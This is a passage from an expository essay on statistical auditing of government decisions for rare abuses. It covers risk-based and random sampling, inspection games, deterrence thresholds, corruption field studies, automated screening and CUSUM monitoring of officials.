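The infection rate to assume within the group is W_i times the overall infection rate that the survey is meant to detect. In the running example, the overall rate is ten in a million. The stratum has a relative risk of 196 and makes up 0.02 of the population, so its weighted risk is 196 / (0.02 × 196 + 0.98 × 1), or 40. The assumed rate in the stratum is therefore 400 in a million, or eight abuses in 20,000 decisions.

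The earlier formula for a single population, 1 − (1 − fv)^K, then gives the detection probability D_i for each group, using the group's own number of infected animals, fraction tested and test sensitivity. For all groups together the detection probability is

D = 1 − (1 − D_1)(1 − D_2)…

This gives the 83 percent calculated above if reviewers are perfect, and 57 percent if they recognise only half the abuses they read. Ausvet's online calculator also reports a "sensitivity ratio", the detection probability under risk-based sampling divided by that under representative sampling. For the mixed design with perfect reviewers, the ratio is 17.

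Real surveillance rarely achieves such gains, because relative risks are seldom near 196. epiR's *Surveillance system sensitivity assuming risk-based sampling on one risk factor*, a page of software documentation, gives an example with three groups of herds whose relative risks are 5, 3 and 1. Testing five herds from each group gives a 94 percent chance of detecting a disease that infects a tenth of all herds. Testing fifteen herds drawn at random gives a 76 percent chance, so risk-based sampling improves the chance by a factor of only about 1.2, although 76 percent leaves little room for improvement. If the relative risk of the stratum in the running example were 4 instead of 196, the mixed design would have about a 15 percent chance of finding an abuse, which is three times the chance with plain random sampling but far below 83 percent.

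*Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* (Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues, 2011), a Swiss study, shows how to combine random and targeted sampling. The researchers wanted a 99 percent chance of detecting a viral cattle disease if it had infected 0.2 percent of farms. A random sample alone would have required 2,259 farms. They instead planned a random sample of 1,158 farms, which had a 90 percent chance of detecting the disease, and added 83 farms from the highest-risk strata, which their model estimated also had a 90 percent chance. The probability that both samples would miss the disease was 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. The combined design needed 1,241 farms and cut the cost of the survey by 40 percent. For a second disease, with weaker risk factors, the saving was 8 percent.

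The claim that the 83 targeted farms are as informative as 1,158 random ones rests on expert opinion. Switzerland had been free of the disease since 1994, so the researchers asked 15 specialists to estimate the relative risk of five factors, such as importing cattle or being close to the border. The median estimates of the most likely value were 4 for four of the factors and 2 for the fifth. Multiplied together, they make a farm with all five factors 512 times as risky as a farm with none. The five yes-or-no factors also divide the 52,176 farms into 32 strata, some of them tiny. Only one farm had all five factors. If the specialists were badly wrong, the targeted farms might add almost nothing, but the random part of the sample would still have its 90 percent chance. An auditor who builds strata from guesses about officials' motives could use the same safeguard, but it would take far more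 reviews, about 206,000 for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of ten abuses by random sampling alone.

Relative risks are more reliable when they come from actual cases. European countries tested about five million sheep and goats and found 6,734 cases of classical scrapie, a brain disease. Di Piazza and colleagues used these cases to calculate that animals that had died or been culled were 1.61 times as likely to have the disease as animals slaughtered for food. *Possible alignment of the EU BSE surveillance with the new WOAH provisions* calculates similar figures for mad cow disease from tests between 2008 and 2024 and finds the highest risk among animals that already showed suspicious symptoms.

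To have its scrapie risk recognized as negligible, Slovenia needed a 95 percent chance each year of detecting the disease if more than 0.1 percent of its older sheep and goats had it. In 2023 the relevant population was 10,474 animals, so the survey had to be able to detect scrapie if about ten were infected. The higher-risk group was only 1.61 times as likely to be infected as the lower-risk group, so targeting it could reduce the testing only slightly, and the country tested a third of the population. It tested all 289 older animals slaughtered for food, but these were in the lower-risk group and, by the formulas above, would be expected to include only about 0.2 of the ten infected animals. Reviewing every case in a stratum does little for detection if the stratum is small and no riskier than the rest.

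The evaluation's conclusion also depended on how well the test worked. In the laboratory the approved tests detected at least 99.6 percent of infections, but in studies of infected goat herds they detected between 47 and 64 percent. Slovenia had tested enough animals in all eight years from 2016 to 2023 if the test detected at least 90 percent of infections, but in only three of those years if it detected 80 percent.

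### Risk scores learned from past audits

After the first year, the auditor can use the findings to revise the strata and sampling fractions, or to train a statistical model that assigns each decision a risk score. A serious objection is that auditors find problems only where they look. A score based on past findings may lead them back to the same places, and what they find there may then be taken as confirmation that the score is right.

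Suppose two offices each make 100,000 decisions, of which 1 percent contain serious errors. For historical reasons, the auditor reads 4,500 files from the first office and 500 from the second, and finds about 45 errors in the first and five in the second. If the auditor divides next year's reviews in proportion to these findings, the first office will again get 4,500 and the second 500. The imbalance can continue indefinitely, even though both offices have the same error rate.

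Weighting each finding by the inverse of its selection probability removes this particular error. The 45 findings each had a 4.5 percent chance of selection and the five each had a 0.5 percent chance, so the estimate for each office is 1,000 errors. Liu recommends the same correction before using old samples to estimate violation rates. It works only if the auditor recorded the selection probabilities and every decision had some chance of selection, so it cannot correct for an office that nobody visited.

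Public complaints can't fully replace those visits. People under-report many harms, and rare categories produce too few reports for reliable monitoring, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), which describes a newer system for online platforms.

The best test of the objection comes from tax audits. The US Internal Revenue Service selects about 15,000 returns a year at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits returns that look suspicious. It trains one of its main risk scores only on the random audits, so that earlier targeting doesn't bias the score. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one sample could serve both purposes. They took random audits from 2006 to 2014, treated them as the whole population, and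 simulated an agency that could choose 600 returns a year and learn from the results.

Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, groups returns by predicted underpayment and draws more from the higher groups. The agency can use Horvitz–Thompson weights to estimate the average underpayment because the draw is random within each group and every group has some chance of being selected. The table compares the method with three simpler ones. Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is how much they varied between simulations.

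| How the agency chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions found the most unpaid tax of any method. Henderson and colleagues suggest that noise in the predictions led the agency to explore other kinds of returns by accident, but caution that this might not be enough in a larger population. The estimate, however, was 16 percent off and varied so little that the agency would have had no sign of the error. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random removed more than half of the bias and reduced revenue by about 5 percent. Adaptive Bin Sampling removed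 nearly all of the bias, but its estimates varied twice as much as those from a random sample.

The simulation treats auditors' findings as the truth, so it cannot show what happens when auditors miss something. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that these audits may measure underreporting at high incomes inaccurately. If auditors cannot recognise a tax shelter, a score trained on their findings will rate the people who use it as low risk, even if every audit was random. A random floor does not fix this, because it corrects only for past choices about whom to audit.

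Rarity is a bigger obstacle to applying this research to targeted abuse. Nearly half of the randomly chosen tax audits led to a correction of at least $200, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from. In the running example, 1,000 random reviews contain 0.01 abuses on average. If all ten abuses are outside the stratum the auditor chose, those reviews will find one about once a century. Even with the right stratum, the auditor finds 1.6 abuses a year and would need about 60 years to collect 100 examples.

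A model trained on this audit would therefore learn almost entirely from ordinary errors. Reviewers who followed its scores would look at rushed decisions and incomplete files, while an abuse hidden behind careful paperwork might get one of the lowest scores. Having a computer score every decision would only spread the same mistake more widely.

The auditor has to get ideas about where abuse occurs from outside the audit, such as from court cases, press investigations and scandals at similar authorities. These sources are biased too, because they mostly cover victims who could make themselves heard. An auditor who uses them to define a stratum of journalists and judges may be selecting people who can draw attention to an abuse as much as people whom officials want to harm.

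If the auditor has two plausible theories about where abuse occurs, testing both is safer. Suppose the eight abuses are equally likely to be in a stratum of 20,000 decisions about public figures or in another of 20,000 about people with personal ties to officials. Putting 4,000 reviews into one stratum gives an 83 percent chance of detection if the auditor picks correctly and 1 percent otherwise, or 42 percent on average. Putting 2,000 into each gives a 57 percent chance whichever theory is right.

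## When the abuser knows how the audit works

The mixed design has an 83 percent chance of detection because it puts 4,000 of its 5,000 reviews in the high-risk stratum, where eight of the ten abuses occur. An official who learns the sampling fractions can commit the abuses outside that stratum. If he moves all ten, the chance of detection falls to 1.0 percent.

If the abuser can get what he wants equally well in either group of decisions, he will choose the group with the smaller sampling fraction. With 5,000 reviews for a million decisions, the overall fraction is 0.5 percent, so raising one group above that level pushes the other below it. The auditor's safest choice against him is therefore to sample both groups at 0.5 percent, which gives the same 4.9 percent chance of detection as a plain random sample. The same reasoning applies to any number of groups.

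| Reviews in the stratum | Reviews elsewhere | Detection if eight of the ten abuses are in the stratum | Detection if all ten are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,900 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1,818 | 3,182 | 54% | 3.2% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 83% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 90% | 0% |

Sampling the same fraction of every stratum guarantees a 4.9 percent chance of detection wherever the abuser acts. The other designs do far better if he stays in the stratum they sample more heavily, but worse if he leaves it, so the auditor has to judge how easily he can move.

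### Inspection games

Arms control negotiators faced this problem in the 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) pointed out that a treaty violator may tamper with the population being sampled to make detection less likely. He asked how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections, for example on items from an assembly line or on seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. Such models are called inspection games, and theorists have since applied them to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995).

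In an inspection game, an inspector checks whether an inspectee follows a rule. The inspectee may gain by breaking it, and the inspector can check only part of what the inspectee does. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes this from quality control, where nobody strategically chooses which items will be defective. Each player has a payoff for every combination of actions. The inspector usually prefers a caught violation to an undetected one, but prefers compliance to both, because even a caught violation means the inspections failed to prevent it.

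The smallest version of Dresher's game has two periods and one inspection. The inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 if the inspector catches him and gets 0 if he obeys. The inspector can catch a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens. If the inspectee knows when the inspection will happen, he will violate in the other period, so the inspector has to choose the period at random.

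But the inspectee can see whether the inspector has come, so equal odds are not the inspector's best choice. Once the inspector has used the inspection in the first period, the inspectee can safely commit a violation in the second. Under the general solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector should inspect in the first period with a probability of only one third. The inspectee then gains a third of a point on average. If the inspectee couldn't see the visits, the inspector could choose either period with equal probability, and the inspectee would gain nothing on average.

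An auditor who reviews files throughout the year while officials watch has the same problem. If the auditor uses up the 5,000 reviews by October, officials can commit abuses until January without risk of review. Drawing the sample after the year ends removes this advantage.

An inspector can often do better by announcing the odds of an inspection, but not the outcome of the draw. If both players act without knowing the other's plan, the inspectee will sometimes violate. If he never did, the inspector would have no reason to inspect, and the inspectee would then gain by violating. Von Stengel, extending Michael Maschler's work from 1966, shows that an inspector who publicly commits to a random schedule should inspect with the same probability as he would without the announcement, but that the inspectee will now obey as long as the inspector has inspections left. Game theorists call this inspector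 leadership. The inspectee must trust the randomising device, such as a roulette wheel, because an inspector who could quietly skip inspections would be tempted to do so.

An auditor can give every decision the same chance of review and still concentrate the reviews on one official. Suppose 200 officials make 5,000 decisions each in a year, and one of them commits all ten abuses. The auditor can sample 5,000 decisions from across the authority, or pick one official at random and read all of that official's decisions. Either way, each decision has a 0.5 percent chance of review. If reviewers can recognise each abuse on its own, the authority-wide sample has a 4.9 percent chance of detecting at least one, compared with 0.5 percent for reading one official's decisions. But if a reviewer has to see at least three of the ten to notice a pattern, the authority-wide sample's chance falls to about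 0.0015 percent, while the chance from reading one official's decisions stays at 0.5 percent.

*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* derives a general rule for dividing inspections between two inspectees. The inspector should spread them across both if each additional inspection adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, and concentrate them on one, chosen at random, if each adds more.

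### Abuses that depend on the victim

Equal fractions are the safest choice only against an official who doesn't care whom he harms. If he wants to ruin a particular journalist, and the auditor has put every decision about that journalist into the stratum, he can't escape the stratum by refusing the journalist a permit instead of ordering an inspection. He could escape it only by choosing a different victim, which would defeat his purpose.

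An official can move a case out of a heavily sampled stratum much more easily when the strata are based on labels that he enters. If the auditor samples "discretionary refusals" heavily and "incomplete applications" lightly, the official can remove a page from the journalist's application and refuse it as incomplete. An auditor who expects evasion should therefore define strata by facts that somebody else records, such as the applicant's identity, profession or past complaints.

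The mixed design is also worth using when the auditor has serious doubts about whether the victims will keep the abuses in the stratum. Suppose the official will either leave eight of the ten abuses there or move them all out. The mixed design then has a better average chance of detection than equal fractions unless the auditor is more than about 95 percent sure that the official can move them all.

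The abuser can still reach a victim from outside the stratum. He can refuse a licence to the journalist's brother, raise the rent on her husband's market stall, or hurt her in ways that leave no record. The auditor can add relatives and their businesses to the stratum, but the same number of reviews then covers a smaller fraction of it. If the stratum grows from 20,000 to 60,000 decisions, the chance that 4,000 reviews will find an abuse falls from 83 percent to 43 percent.

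### What a random floor buys

The mixed design's 1,000 random reviews outside the stratum are unlikely to catch an official who moves a handful of abuses there. There would have to be about 2,900 abuses outside the stratum for these reviews to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

The floor keeps estimates for the whole authority unbiased and can also reveal large shifts in behaviour. For example, clerks may become careless with files they know the auditor rarely reads. If their error rate outside the stratum rises from 1 to 2 percent, the auditor can expect 20 errors in the 1,000 reviews instead of 10, which is usually enough to notice. The auditor would also notice if officials moved thousands of abuses out of the stratum.

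Aslam and colleagues favour a similar minimum in election audits, with at least one precinct from every county. A larger minimum gives more protection against an official who can move outside the stratum, but leaves fewer reviews for the stratum itself. In the table above, raising the number of reviews outside the stratum from 1,000 to 3,182 increases the chance of catching him there from 1.0 to 3.2 percent, but lowers the chance of catching him in the stratum from 83 to 54 percent.

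### How much sampling deters an abuser

An audit can also prevent abuses without finding any, if officials expect to lose more from abuse than they gain. Let G be what an abuse is worth to the official if nobody finds it, C what he loses if the auditor catches him, and f the sampling fraction. If obeying the rules is worth nothing to him and reviewers are perfect, he can expect an average payoff of

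(1 − f)G − fC

Abuse stops paying when f exceeds

G / (G + C)

This is a special case of the threshold von Stengel gives for a general inspection game. Suppose the official gains 10 from an abuse in the stratum that contains the people he most wants to harm, and 1 from an abuse elsewhere. If the auditor catches him, he loses his job and pension, a loss of 100.

| | In the stratum | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
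| Value of an undetected abuse | 10 | 1 |
| Loss if the auditor catches him | 100 | 100 |
| Sampling fraction needed | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Reviews needed | 1,818 | 9,703 |

Deterring both kinds of abuse takes about 11,500 reviews, but the auditor's budget of 5,000 is enough to deter only the graver kind. The 3,182 reviews left after that cover 0.32 percent of the other cases, where an abuse is still worth 0.67 to the official on average.

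Equal sampling fractions deter neither kind of abuse. At 0.5 percent, the average payoff is 9.45 for an abuse in the stratum and 0.5 for one elsewhere. Equal sampling therefore guarantees the highest chance of detecting an official who can move his abuses, but does not deter him from the ones he values most. An auditor who cares more about preventing grave abuses than about catching minor ones should sample the stratum more heavily even if the official can leave it, because by leaving he gives up at least nine tenths of what he wanted.

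The figure of 1,818 leaves no margin for error. If reviewers recognise only half the abuses they read, the auditor needs twice as many reviews in the stratum. The official may also be less afraid of losing his job than the auditor assumes. The 4,000 reviews of the mixed design would deter him as long as his loss from getting caught was more than 40.

The calculation also treats each abuse separately, although an authority can dismiss someone only once. If an official commits ten abuses in the stratum at a sampling fraction of 9.1 percent, he can expect to keep gains of about 91 and has a 61 percent chance of losing 100, so on average he comes out about 30 ahead. The audit would need a sampling fraction of 16.5 percent, or 3,300 reviews, to make all ten together unprofitable. An official with enough enemies to target may find a single penalty worth risking at almost any sampling fraction.

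### When no penalty follows

As the penalty shrinks, the threshold approaches 100 percent. If the official loses only 10 when the auditor catches him, the auditor has to review half the stratum, or 10,000 decisions. If he loses nothing beyond the gain from the abuse, the auditor has to review every decision to make abuse pointless.

Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection may not deter a violator who doesn't expect the consequences to outweigh the gain. He also distinguished measures that only restore the situation the injured country would have been in without the agreement from measures that go further. An authority that reverses an abusive refusal and does nothing else has only restored the situation. The applicant gets her permit, and the official is no worse off than if he had granted it at first.

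The abuser may have good reasons to expect nothing worse. He may have acted on his superior's orders, be friends with the person who decides on discipline, or be about to retire. More reviews won't deter him then, but they may still help victims whose cases the auditor finds.

### Sample sizes in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. It can't measure every container in a large store, so it works out how many containers someone would have to tamper with to obtain a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute* gives the agency's measure of performance as the probability of finding at least one tampered container when that many have been tampered with.

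The sample size comes from the same approximate formula that gives 259,000 reviews for ten abuses in a million decisions, with containers replacing decisions and falsified containers replacing abuses.

Suppose a store holds 400 containers, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms, so the operator could remove that much by emptying four containers. Inspectors would have to check about 175 containers to have a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one of the four. For the same chance of selecting at least one of four abuses among a million decisions, an authority would have to review about 438,000.

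The operator could instead take half a kilogram from each of 16 containers. Inspectors would then need to check only 54 containers to have a 90 percent chance of selecting one of the 16, but they might not notice that a quarter of its contents was missing. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* therefore separates the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of identifying it. Inspectors can take quick measurements of many items and more sensitive measurements of a smaller sample. An official who wears someone down with twenty petty rulings instead of one outrageous one similarly makes the abuse more likely to be sampled but harder to recognize, so an auditor may also want to check many files quickly and investigate a few in much more depth.

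Timing also matters because the operator can gain more from a longer diversion. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a year with four periods and a full inventory at the end that always reveals a diversion. With no inspection in between, a penalty deters only if it exceeds four periods' gain. One surprise inspection at the end of the first, second or third period lowers this threshold to 1.83 periods' gain if the inspector picks the date at random with the optimal probabilities. Their payoff table also implies that an inspection on a known date in the middle of the year would lower it to 2, so randomising adds little here. Randomising matters far more in Dresher's game, where an inspector who comes in the wrong period finds nothing.

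Statisticians can only guess what penalty a country fears and what gain it hopes for, because these are political facts. Avenhaus and Krieger recount that IAEA administrators wanted to set a common detection probability for countries with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett objected that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". Officials also differ in what they have to gain and lose, so a sampling fraction that deters one may not deter another.

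### What happened when audits became likelier

Field experiments suggest that a higher risk of audit reduces corruption, but by much less than the simple model predicts. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants. He randomly chose some of them and told them, before construction began, that the central audit agency would definitely audit their project, up from the usual chance of about 4 percent. To measure theft independently of the auditors, he had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads, check local prices and ask villagers about wages. He then compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent.

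On average, about 24 percent of the money was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, but almost 20 percent was still missing in the audited villages. Olken's partial explanation is that the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found anything that would prove a crime. Prosecutions were rare, although auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials risked public shame. Although the sampling fraction was 100 percent, reviewer sensitivity and the expected penalty both seem to have been low.

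Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives. Olken regards this as suggestive evidence that they replaced one form of corruption with another. It is a small-scale example of the evasion auditors have to expect when some abuses are easier to find than others.

Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller has picked municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made later legal action 20 percent more likely. They attributed 72 percent of the reduction to fear of legal consequences, using a model of how mayors respond to elections and the courts. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits the view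 that detection deters mainly when a penalty follows.

Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig. In 2009, the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* studied bureaucrats instead of mayors in the same Brazilian programme. The only short-run improvement it found was in managerial practices. This improvement lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities.

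These studies measured widespread theft, which auditors could expect to find almost anywhere they went. Mayors in Brazil seem to have learned from audits nearby. Where there were local media, one more audited neighbour reduced a municipality's corruption by 7.5 percent. In the running example, a plain random sample finds an abuse about once in 20 years, so officials would have little to learn from and might reasonably conclude that the auditor never catches anyone.

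### Who draws the sample, and when

An auditor can publish the sampling fractions but should keep the selection secret until the decisions are final. An official who knows in advance which files the auditor will read can commit his abuses in the others, where the audit has no chance of detecting them. In their election audits, Aslam and colleagues assume that the cheat acts before officials draw the sample. Olken could name the audited villages in advance because he wanted to see how they would respond to knowing they would be audited. If an agency that audits 4 percent of projects did the same every year, officials running the other 96 percent would know they were safe. The 2009 Brazilian experiment avoided this by announcing the odds of an audit without naming who would be audited.

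The files also have to be out of the official's reach before the draw. If he learns that the auditor has selected one of his ten abuses, and he still has the file for a day, he can add a forged inspection note. If the auditor replaces missing files with new draws, the official can just report the file as missing. He would have to do this for only one file every 20 years on average, and the error rate would look normal. The auditor should therefore copy or seal all the files before drawing, and investigate every missing file instead of replacing it.

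Holding the draw in public makes it harder to rig and can protect the people selected from suspicion. After the 1976 elections, the US Federal Election Commission used a computer to pick 10 percent of House seats at random and audited the campaigns there. It didn't publish the list, so voters who later heard of an audit might have thought the commission suspected wrongdoing. The Regulatory Review's *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance* contrasts this with California, where the campaign finance regulator holds its draws in public and posts the results on its website. Auditors can hold a public draw without warning an abuser which decisions they will check, as long as they wait until the decisions are final.

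Random selection is of little use if the abuser controls the auditor. Olken warns that monitors may themselves be corruptible, in which case more monitoring may only lead officials to share the proceeds with them. Brazil tries to prevent this by hiring auditors through competitive exams, paying them well and sending them in teams of 10 to 15 for a week or two. A central office randomly selects the projects they inspect, and they can't add or drop any themselves. Avis and colleagues cite earlier research that found no sign of auditors manipulating their reports.

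People subject to an audit can weaken it as effectively by controlling its budget as by controlling the auditors. The Federal Election Commission found violations in 43 percent of the campaigns it audited. Members of Congress, whose own campaigns could be selected, complained about the audits at hearings and questioned the random selection, and the programme then lost its funding. To prevent this, a legislature can fix the audit's budget several years in advance, or let a body whose members aren't audited set it.

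## Screening every decision, tracking officials and using complaints

Human reviewers can read only 5,000 of the million decisions in the running example. Automated screening software can check all of them for warning signs, such as a refusal that contradicts the same official's earlier rulings, and flag the suspicious ones for people to review.

Suppose a screen flags 80 percent of abuses and 1 percent of all other decisions. It will flag about eight of the ten abuses and 10,000 other decisions. The auditor can review half of these flags, so each abuse has a 40 percent chance of reaching a reviewer (0.8 × 0.5). The chance that at least one of the ten abuses reaches a reviewer is 99 percent (1 − 0.6^10). If reviewers recognise only half the abuses they read, the chance of detecting at least one is 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10).

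Because only one decision in 100,000 is an abuse, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces about 1,250 false alarms for every real abuse flagged. Reviewers who work through 5,000 flags in a year will find an abuse about once every three months, and by then they may be in the habit of clearing files. For half of the flags to be real, the screen could wrongly flag no more than eight of the million decisions.

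Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring more warning signs before the screen flags a decision, but the number of flags depends heavily on the threshold. If software checks for 1,000 signs, each of which turns up by chance in 0.5 percent of innocent decisions, an innocent decision will show five signs on average. A threshold of ten signs would flag more than 30,000 of every million innocent decisions, and a threshold of fifteen would flag about 200. This calculation assumes that the signs occur independently. In real files they cluster, because an unusual case tends to be unusual in several ways, so many more innocent decisions would reach fifteen.

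If the screen produces a score, the auditor can read the 5,000 flagged decisions with the highest scores instead of a random half. This finds more abuses as long as real abuses tend to score higher than false alarms. But an official who learns the cutoff knows how high his decisions can score without being read.

The 80 percent figure is also hard to establish, because an auditor would have to test the screen on known abuses, which are few. If the screen flags eight out of ten past cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 44 to 97 percent. It may also do worse on undiscovered abuses, since all ten test cases had already been caught.

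### Abuses built to pass the screen

An official who knows what the screen looks for can prepare his files to avoid being flagged. If it compares refusals with earlier rulings, he can invent a fact that distinguishes the new case. The table shows how the detection probability falls as he gets better at evading the screen, assuming that the screen still produces 10,000 false alarms and the auditor reviews half of all flags.

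| Chance that the screen flags an abuse | Detection probability, perfect reviewers | Detection probability, reviewers who recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 89% |
| 20% | 65% | 40% |
| 5% | 22% | 12% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the fourth row, the official has made his abuses look like ordinary decisions, so the screen flags them at the same 1 percent rate. Each abuse then has a 0.5 percent chance of review, the same as in a simple random sample. The audit does worse than random sampling only if he makes his abuses look more innocent than the average decision, for example by documenting them with unusual care.

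If the official disguises all ten abuses the same way and the screen has an 80 percent chance of recognising that disguise, the chance of detection in the first row is 80 percent instead of 99.

Screening has one advantage over sampling when an official has found a new trick. Once the auditor learns of the trick, programmers can add a check for it to the software and rerun the software on every decision from earlier years, provided the authority has kept the records.

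### Sampling what the screen passed

Reading flagged decisions cannot show how many abuses the screen missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that selects items for later review, such as a search that picks out documents for lawyers to read. If two authorities had identical flagged files, but one had no abuses among its unflagged decisions and the other had hundreds, an auditor who read only the flagged files could not tell which was which.

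So the auditor has to sample the unflagged decisions too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that ruling out m or more missed items takes a number of reviews on the order of

N₀ / m

where N₀ is the number of unflagged items. A more elaborate procedure can improve on this only by a constant factor, even if the auditor chooses each item in light of the previous ones and also reads everything the screen flagged. A simple random sample that turns up no missed items already achieves this rate.

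In the running example, the screen leaves about 990,000 decisions unflagged. To rule out ten or more missed abuses with 95 percent confidence, the auditor would need to review about 256,000 of these decisions and find no abuses. That is only slightly fewer than the 259,000 reviews needed without a screen, because the flagged decisions make up just 1 percent of the total.

Suppose the auditor moves 1,000 reviews from the flagged decisions to the unflagged ones. If the screen works as intended, the detection probability falls only from 99 to 98 percent. But if the screen missed all ten abuses, the 1,000 reviews have a 99 percent chance of finding none of them. A clean result therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the screen missed fewer than about 3,000 abuses.

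This limit sounds much more reassuring as a rate, 0.3 percent of unflagged decisions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn about such figures. If 1 percent of all items are relevant, and the relevant items the filter missed make up at most 0.5 percent of all items, the filter may have caught only half of the relevant ones.

Like the random floor, these reviews are more useful for tracking ordinary errors than for finding abuses. The auditor must settle on the screen and the audit rule before looking at the results. If reviewers find a missed case and programmers adjust the software to catch it, the auditor needs a new sample to test the adjusted version.

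### Adding up evidence about each official

An auditor who keeps drawing plain random samples becomes more likely to find an abuse over time. If ten abuses occur each year and each has a 0.5 percent chance of review, the probability of detecting at least one rises from 4.9 percent after one year to 22 percent after five, by which time there are 50 victims.

Evidence builds up faster if the auditor groups it by official. Suppose again that 200 officials make 5,000 decisions each in a year and that one of them commits all ten abuses. These are only 0.001 percent of the authority's decisions but 0.2 percent of that official's. If appeals exposed every wrong decision, an honest official would have about 50 a year and the abuser about 60. That difference is still too small to identify the abuser, because about 18 of the 199 honest officials would reach 60 by chance.

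The auditor can do better by counting something that abusers do often and honest officials do rarely. Suppose an honest official issues five emergency orders a year on average, and the abuser issues ten more to harm his victims.

| What the auditor counts in a year | Honest average | Abuser's average | Honest ones that reach the abuser's average by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per official | 50 | 60 | 18 of 199 |
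| Emergency orders per official | 5 | 15 | 0.05 of 199 |
| Emergency orders per office of ten officials | 50 | 60 | 2 of 19 |

If the auditor investigates every official with 12 or more emergency orders, there is a 96 percent chance that the abuser will be among them, along with about one honest colleague. Reading all their emergency orders takes fewer than 30 reviews. If the records name only the office and not the official who signed each order, as in the last row, the abuser's orders are counted together with those of nine honest colleagues, and he is nearly as hard to find as in the first row.

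The example relies on two assumptions that make abuse easier to detect. It assumes that all honest officials have the same average, but an official who handles dangerous buildings will issue more emergency orders than one who handles market stalls. It also assumes that the abuser uses the same power every time. An official who harms one person with an emergency order, another with a tax inspection and a third with a lost file barely changes any single count.

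### Cumulative-sum charts and sequential tests

Waiting until the end of the year to compare counts gives an abuser extra time. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, instead keeps a running score for each official and raises an alarm as soon as the score crosses a threshold. *Debate*, an article on how to monitor surgeons, gives a version that adjusts for the risk of each operation:

X_t = max(0, X_{t−1} + m_t)

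X_t is the score after patient t, and it starts at zero. The amount m_t depends on whether the patient died:

- after a death, m_t = log[R / (1 − p_t + R·p_t)]
- after a survival, m_t = log[1 / (1 − p_t + R·p_t)]

Here p_t is the patient's expected probability of death, and R is the factor increase in the odds of death that the chart should detect, so R = 2 means a doubling. Each m_t is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome if the odds had doubled, divided by its probability if they were normal.

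If the patient had a 10 percent risk of dying, a death adds 0.60 to the score and a survival subtracts 0.10. If the risk was 50 percent, a death adds only 0.29 and a survival subtracts 0.41. Surgeons who take on difficult cases are therefore not penalised for expected deaths. An auditor could apply the same formula to permit refusals by replacing death with a successful appeal and estimating p_t from the type of case.

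Because the score can't fall below zero, a surgeon can't build up credit from a long run of good results. If his patients start dying more often after ten good years, the score begins to rise straight away.

The sequential probability ratio test uses the same likelihood ratios but has no floor at zero. It has an upper boundary, where the auditor concludes that the odds have increased, and a lower one, where the auditor concludes that they have not. Between the boundaries, the auditor keeps watching. The statistician Abraham Wald derived approximate values for them:

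upper boundary = log[(1 − β) / α]

lower boundary = log[β / (1 − α)]

where α is the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing a real increase. If both are 5 percent, the boundaries are 2.94 and −2.94, which means that the evidence has to favour one conclusion by 19 to 1.

A 5 percent risk of a false alarm is reasonable for one official, but among 199 honest ones it produces about ten false alarms. Reducing that risk, α, to 0.1 percent cuts the expected number to 0.2. It also raises the upper boundary to 6.86, so the auditor needs more than twice as much evidence, and the abuser has time to harm more people before the alarm.

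Without a floor, an official's good results build up credit, which can delay detection if the official later turns to abuse. One remedy is to restart the test regularly. The hospital charts in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* restarted at the beginning of each year.

Neither method is likely to catch an official whose numbers stay close to normal. Suppose he usually issues five emergency orders a year and the chart is set to detect a doubling. His score will tend to rise only if he issues more than about seven a year. He could therefore harm two people a year with little risk of an alarm, and have 20 victims after ten years.

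### Harold Shipman

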